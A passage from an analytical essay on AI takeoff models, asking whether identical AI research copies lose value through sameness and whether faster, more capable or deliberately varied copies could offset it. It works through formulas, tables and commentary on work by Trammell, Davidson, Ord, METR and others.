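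This matters because AI could expand the research workforce far beyond anything in the data. The US research workforce grew over several decades, while people developed better instruments, computers and ways of sharing results. Even if the ceiling was low at every point, these improvements could have raised it ahead of the workforce. A company that increased its research workforce 100-fold within months might not have time to improve its tools to match.

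Past growth rates still provide some information. If software quality has grown more slowly than research input, AI that improves itself on a fixed number of chips won't cause an explosion in Trammell's model either. If it has grown faster, the usual models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model the answer also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. So the estimates of r collected earlier, most of which are above 1, aren't enough by themselves to show whether an explosion would happen. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one incomplete, especially for predicting when it would happen.

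Trammell's belief that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit is a judgment. If some fields were already close to their ceilings, the λ fitted to their history would include part of the ceiling's effect, and adding a separate ceiling would count that part twice.

The experiments with AI agents might provide better evidence, because researchers can increase the number of agents much faster than the tools improve. The drop in scores among Wang and colleagues' largest teams could indicate a limit, but the evidence is weak, and better software might raise it.

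### Replies to the model

Davidson has criticized Trammell's model. A participant in an online discussion of the paper thought some of Davidson's criticisms were good, but that the correct ones concerned using the model to predict when AI will reach certain abilities, not how fast takeoff will go. The equations partly support that distinction, because a ceiling matters only when there are more researchers than the tools can handle, which is more likely after full automation than before it. Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which includes Trammell's argument among the uncertainties in its own estimates.

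The same participant pointed out that the model limits research but not production. Robots that build more robots could keep expanding the economy even if research had reached its ceiling, because a second identical robot is useful, unlike a second identical paper. The participant thought this could lead to an economic singularity. In the simplest version, though, where technology improves exponentially and each robot builds others at a rate proportional to the level of technology, the number of robots grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time.

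The participant's main objection was that AI might eventually remove the coordination limit. AI agents now communicate mostly in text, which conveys only part of what a model computes. If copies could exchange their internal states directly, remember what they had done and keep learning, they could more easily avoid repeating each other's work. The participant didn't expect this soon, but thought it likely in the longer term. The sequence of experiments would then be the more important limit.

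Exchanging internal states would probably make it much easier for copies to share results and combine work. It would help less with a shortage of ideas, because copies that knew each other's plans perfectly could still run out of new ideas, like the copies with the shared list. Continued learning is more likely to help with that, but copies that constantly shared everything they learned might lose some of the differences that came from their separate experiences.

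## Can faster, better or deliberately varied copies make up the loss?

A company that improves its software can run fewer copies faster, train a more capable model, or train versions that differ from each other, instead of running more copies of the same model.

### Fewer, faster copies

When AI workers replace human researchers, Davidson and Houlden's formula gives this speed-up in progress:

n^(λα) · v^α

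Here n is the number of AI workers that replace each human, and v is each AI worker's thinking speed as a multiple of a human's. Every row of the table has 900 times the original labor and uses α = 0.5.

| AI workers per human replaced | Speed of each worker | Speed-up at λ = 0.6 | Speed-up at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 48 | 60 |

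Davidson defended the penalty in his 2023 model by arguing that a harsh penalty would make it massively valuable to run fewer copies faster, and would therefore increase the jump in progress when AI takes over the research. The table supports his claim about fewer, faster copies, since going from 900 workers to 30 faster ones doubles the speed-up at a λ of 0.6 and nearly triples it at 0.4. But a harsher penalty increases the jump only in the last row, where the AI workforce is a tenth the size of the human one. It does so there because a harsher penalty means the larger human staff was wasting more of its effort.

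*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to work with AI. Under this law, the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much parallel work can speed up the whole job. The paper treats the novel part of a project as the sequential part. If a fifth of a project is novel, no number of copies can make the project more than five times as fast, but faster copies also speed up the novel fifth.

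Fewer copies also lose less from being similar. Suppose AI workers replace a single researcher, and their contributions have a correlation of 0.01 in the saturating count. At a λ of 0.6, the 900 copies speed up progress by a factor of 3.9, instead of 7.7 without the correlation. The 30 faster copies speed it up by 14 instead of 15, and the one very fast worker by the full 30. But speed doesn't give a researcher new kinds of ideas. A single copy with 50 ideas can remember which ones it has tried, so it never repeats one, but it also runs out of ideas sooner.

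Hardware limits how far a company can trade copies for speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can speed up a single copy only so much. Chips also do more total work when they serve many copies together. Doubling the speed of the copies therefore tends to reduce their number by more than half. By the formula, doubling the speed is still worthwhile if the company keeps at least one copy in 2^(1/λ), which is about one in 3.2 at a λ of 0.6 and one in 5.7 at 0.4.

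Fast thinkers also have to wait for experiments. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiments, and the two can't overlap, a researcher who thinks 900 times as fast finishes in 10.1 days, which is 9.9 times as fast. The table gives 30 because the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for slow experiments. A participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Model expected extra planning time to quickly lose value until new results came in. Companies might avoid part of this problem. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the developers' introduction to that model, suggests that a company with vast amounts of AI labor could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

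Ord doubts that anyone can shorten the feedback loop indefinitely. He discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, speed would end up doubling every three months.

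The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates that it takes seconds to redesign the software around a model, months to improve the initial training, and decades to replace the current technology for printing chips. He expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else changes. Speed could therefore make up for the copies' similarity early in a takeoff but stop helping later, when progress is limited by how long training runs and factories take.

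### Better copies

In the AI Futures Model, research taste multiplies the value of every experiment, however many workers there are. The model's developers contrast this with Davidson and Houlden's focus on how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. The developers expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, because extra coding labor helps less as computing power for experiments runs short.

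In this model, a modest improvement in taste can make up for a lot of wasted labor. Throughput depends on the square root of coding labor, so wasting half of the labor reduces throughput by at most 29%. Taste that is 1.41 times as good, which is about 0.8 standard deviations better on the model's scale for human researchers, makes up for that. Making up for the loss of 90% of the labor would take an improvement of at most 2.7 standard deviations.

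The scale is less certain beyond the human range. A commenter asked whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would really have research ideas 50 times as good, as the scale implies. One of the developers cited a survey of 12 people suggesting that each standard deviation adds about the same percentage up to the level of top researchers, but warned against relying on it much.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with no separate role for taste and only 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. In the model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks as AI takes over others, and those remaining tasks always limit how fast research progresses. Doubling research labor makes progress only 7% to 27% faster. The median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by 2032, partly because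 computing power keeps growing.

In METR's model, a diversity discount would have no effect because AI labor is never in short supply. The model also never reaches full automation, where the discount should matter most.

### Can better researchers be counted as more copies?

Forethought's model converts quality improvements into an equivalent number of copies. Ord calls the result of models that count AI labor this way a "labour explosion" and considers it a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

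A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's post questioned this conversion. They argued that a few months into an intelligence explosion, AI might make discoveries in a month that no number of human researchers could. A new model might also approach research in a way nobody had tried, and easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it to find. If that's right, each new model gives its copies a new supply of ideas to work on, so they aren't limited to sharing the old one.

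One of the modelers agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better researchers, and gave an example of how to convert quality into numbers. If one standard deviation more ability speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, and tripling the number of researchers does the same, then a genius who speeds it up tenfold is 5.7 standard deviations better and counts as about 510 average researchers. The modeler granted that in reality no number of average researchers might match the genius, and that literal copies can't keep helping without limit. But the equation uses "copies" mostly as a unit for quality, so the modeler hoped that the two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out.

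Identical copies are a poorer substitute for a more capable researcher than varied researchers are. If N copies are worth only N^0.8 varied researchers, it takes about 2,400 copies to match the genius. If the value of adding copies levels off, there may be no number that is enough. Similarity among copies doesn't make the genius less useful, so a modeler should discount only the part of software progress that goes into running more copies.

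If a share x of software progress goes into more copies and the rest into better ones, the returns to research become:

r · (1 − x(1 − θ))

With an r of 1.2 and a θ of 0.8, this gives 0.96 if all the progress goes into copies, 1.08 if half of it does, and 1.2 if none does. Progress keeps accelerating if less than five sixths of it goes into copies. Even if extra copies added nothing, progress would keep accelerating if more than five sixths of it went into quality.

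This depends on quality being worth as much as Forethought assumes. The same modeler calculated that, under their median assumptions, ten times the effective training compute speeds up research fourfold. A second calculation gave a speed-up of only 2.2 times, based on a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of the computing power separating weaker experts from stronger ones. At Forethought's median p of 0.3, matching the first speed-up by adding copies would take about 100 times as many, and matching the second would take about 14 times as many. The modeler called this a fairly big discrepancy and said they might have given quality too much weight.

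In Tadepalli's model, greater capability can't make up for a shortage of effective labor, even if sameness pushes the efficiency returns below 1, because a company whose AI can do more kinds of tasks has to spread the same chips across all of them. This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Tadepalli counts doing an existing task better as efficiency rather than capability. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, too, the benefit of more intelligent AI depends on its productivity, the share of tasks it performs and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

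### Shared taste and shared mistakes

Copies of a model with excellent research taste still share its errors. Baig, Joren and Benton tested taste in AI safety research by asking AI models which of two proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and Baig's team estimated that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

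Better judgment can make up for copies making the same mistakes, but the copies have to be well above the level of the researchers they replace. If five researchers are each right 77% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 92% of the time. Five copies that always make the same mistakes gain nothing from voting, so each copy would have to be right 92% of the time to do as well. Real researchers share some mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

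Experiments can reveal many shared mistakes, but not if the copies are also wrong about what to measure. A recent forecast gives some idea of how much this could matter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted their model by splitting research taste into two skills:

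- Transfer determines how much of an improvement in a small experiment carries over to a large one. Copies can learn this by comparing the results.
- Validity determines how well the measured results match the real value of the research. This is much harder to check.

If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the adapted model predicts that in June 2027 AI will be at least as good as top experts at almost all intellectual work. If validity improves by only 0.5, the date moves to February 2029. The model has no variable for sameness, but sameness would do the most harm to validity, since every copy could be pursuing the same misleading measure. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the 20-month delay shows how sensitive the forecast is to validity, not how long the delay is likely to be.

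The participant who doubted the value of extra planning also said that good taste comes from experience with past experiments and becomes less reliable as research moves into unfamiliar areas. Copies with the same experience would tend to make the same mistakes there, while varied researchers would probably make different ones.

### Copies trained to differ

Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human teams of the same size. Neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, so a company could fine-tune copies (train them further on chosen material) in different ways or let each one keep learning from its own work. He doesn't estimate when that would happen or how much it would cost.

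In the example with 1,000 ideas, where 200 varied people proposed about 181 distinct ideas and 200 near-identical copies proposed 49, a deliberately varied team of copies could slightly outperform the people. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the model, each with a different set of 50 ideas, and runs ten copies of each. Those 200 copies would propose about 183 distinct ideas. They do slightly better than the people because the company can make sure the versions don't overlap, whereas nobody plans a human research community that way.

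With just four versions of the AI, 56 copies propose as many distinct ideas as 200 identical ones. Even if creating and running the versions used up 70% of a company's computing power, it would still get more distinct ideas than it would from identical copies, as long as the versions were equally able.

But the example works only if further training can give a model ideas it didn't have before. Most of the evidence is about methods that need less compute, such as different starting directions and reworded prompts, and none of it shows an AI team producing more varied research ideas than equally able people. The similarity between companies' models also suggests that some kinds of training may change a model's style more than its ideas.

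Variety could also make coordination harder, because copies trained apart would no longer start with identical weights. Companies would be tempted to replace weaker versions with copies of the best one. This would improve average results at first, but the variety would disappear unless they kept paying to maintain it.

### A discount that changes over time

If investment makes the copies more varied, the discount shrinks during the takeoff. A shrinking discount affects the forecast differently from a fixed one, even when both start at the same size.

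The table uses Forethought's median exponents and an initial software doubling time of one month without any discount. In the last row, the copies waste 90% of their labor at the start, and the useful part grows by 26% with each doubling of software until none is wasted after ten doublings.

| Discount | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 0.7 months | 8.6 months |
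| Copies always waste 90% | 2 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| Waste falls from 90% to zero | 1.9 months | 0.8 months | 12.6 months |

The shrinking discount makes progress start slowly and then accelerate more sharply than it would without any discount. Each doubling takes about 90% as long as the one before, compared with 97% in the other two rows. While the copies are becoming more varied, better software increases both their number and the share of their work that counts, so r is temporarily 1.6 instead of 1.2. Extrapolating from r measured during this period would overestimate the speed of takeoff, because the extra acceleration ends when no waste is left to remove.

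If the discount is modelled as a smaller exponent, investment can also determine whether progress accelerates. Better training that raised θ from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase r from 0.96 to 1.08, so progress would start to accelerate instead of slowing. For a company already running a million copies, it would also immediately quadruple their effective number, from about 63,000 to 250,000, and make progress 1.5 times as fast.
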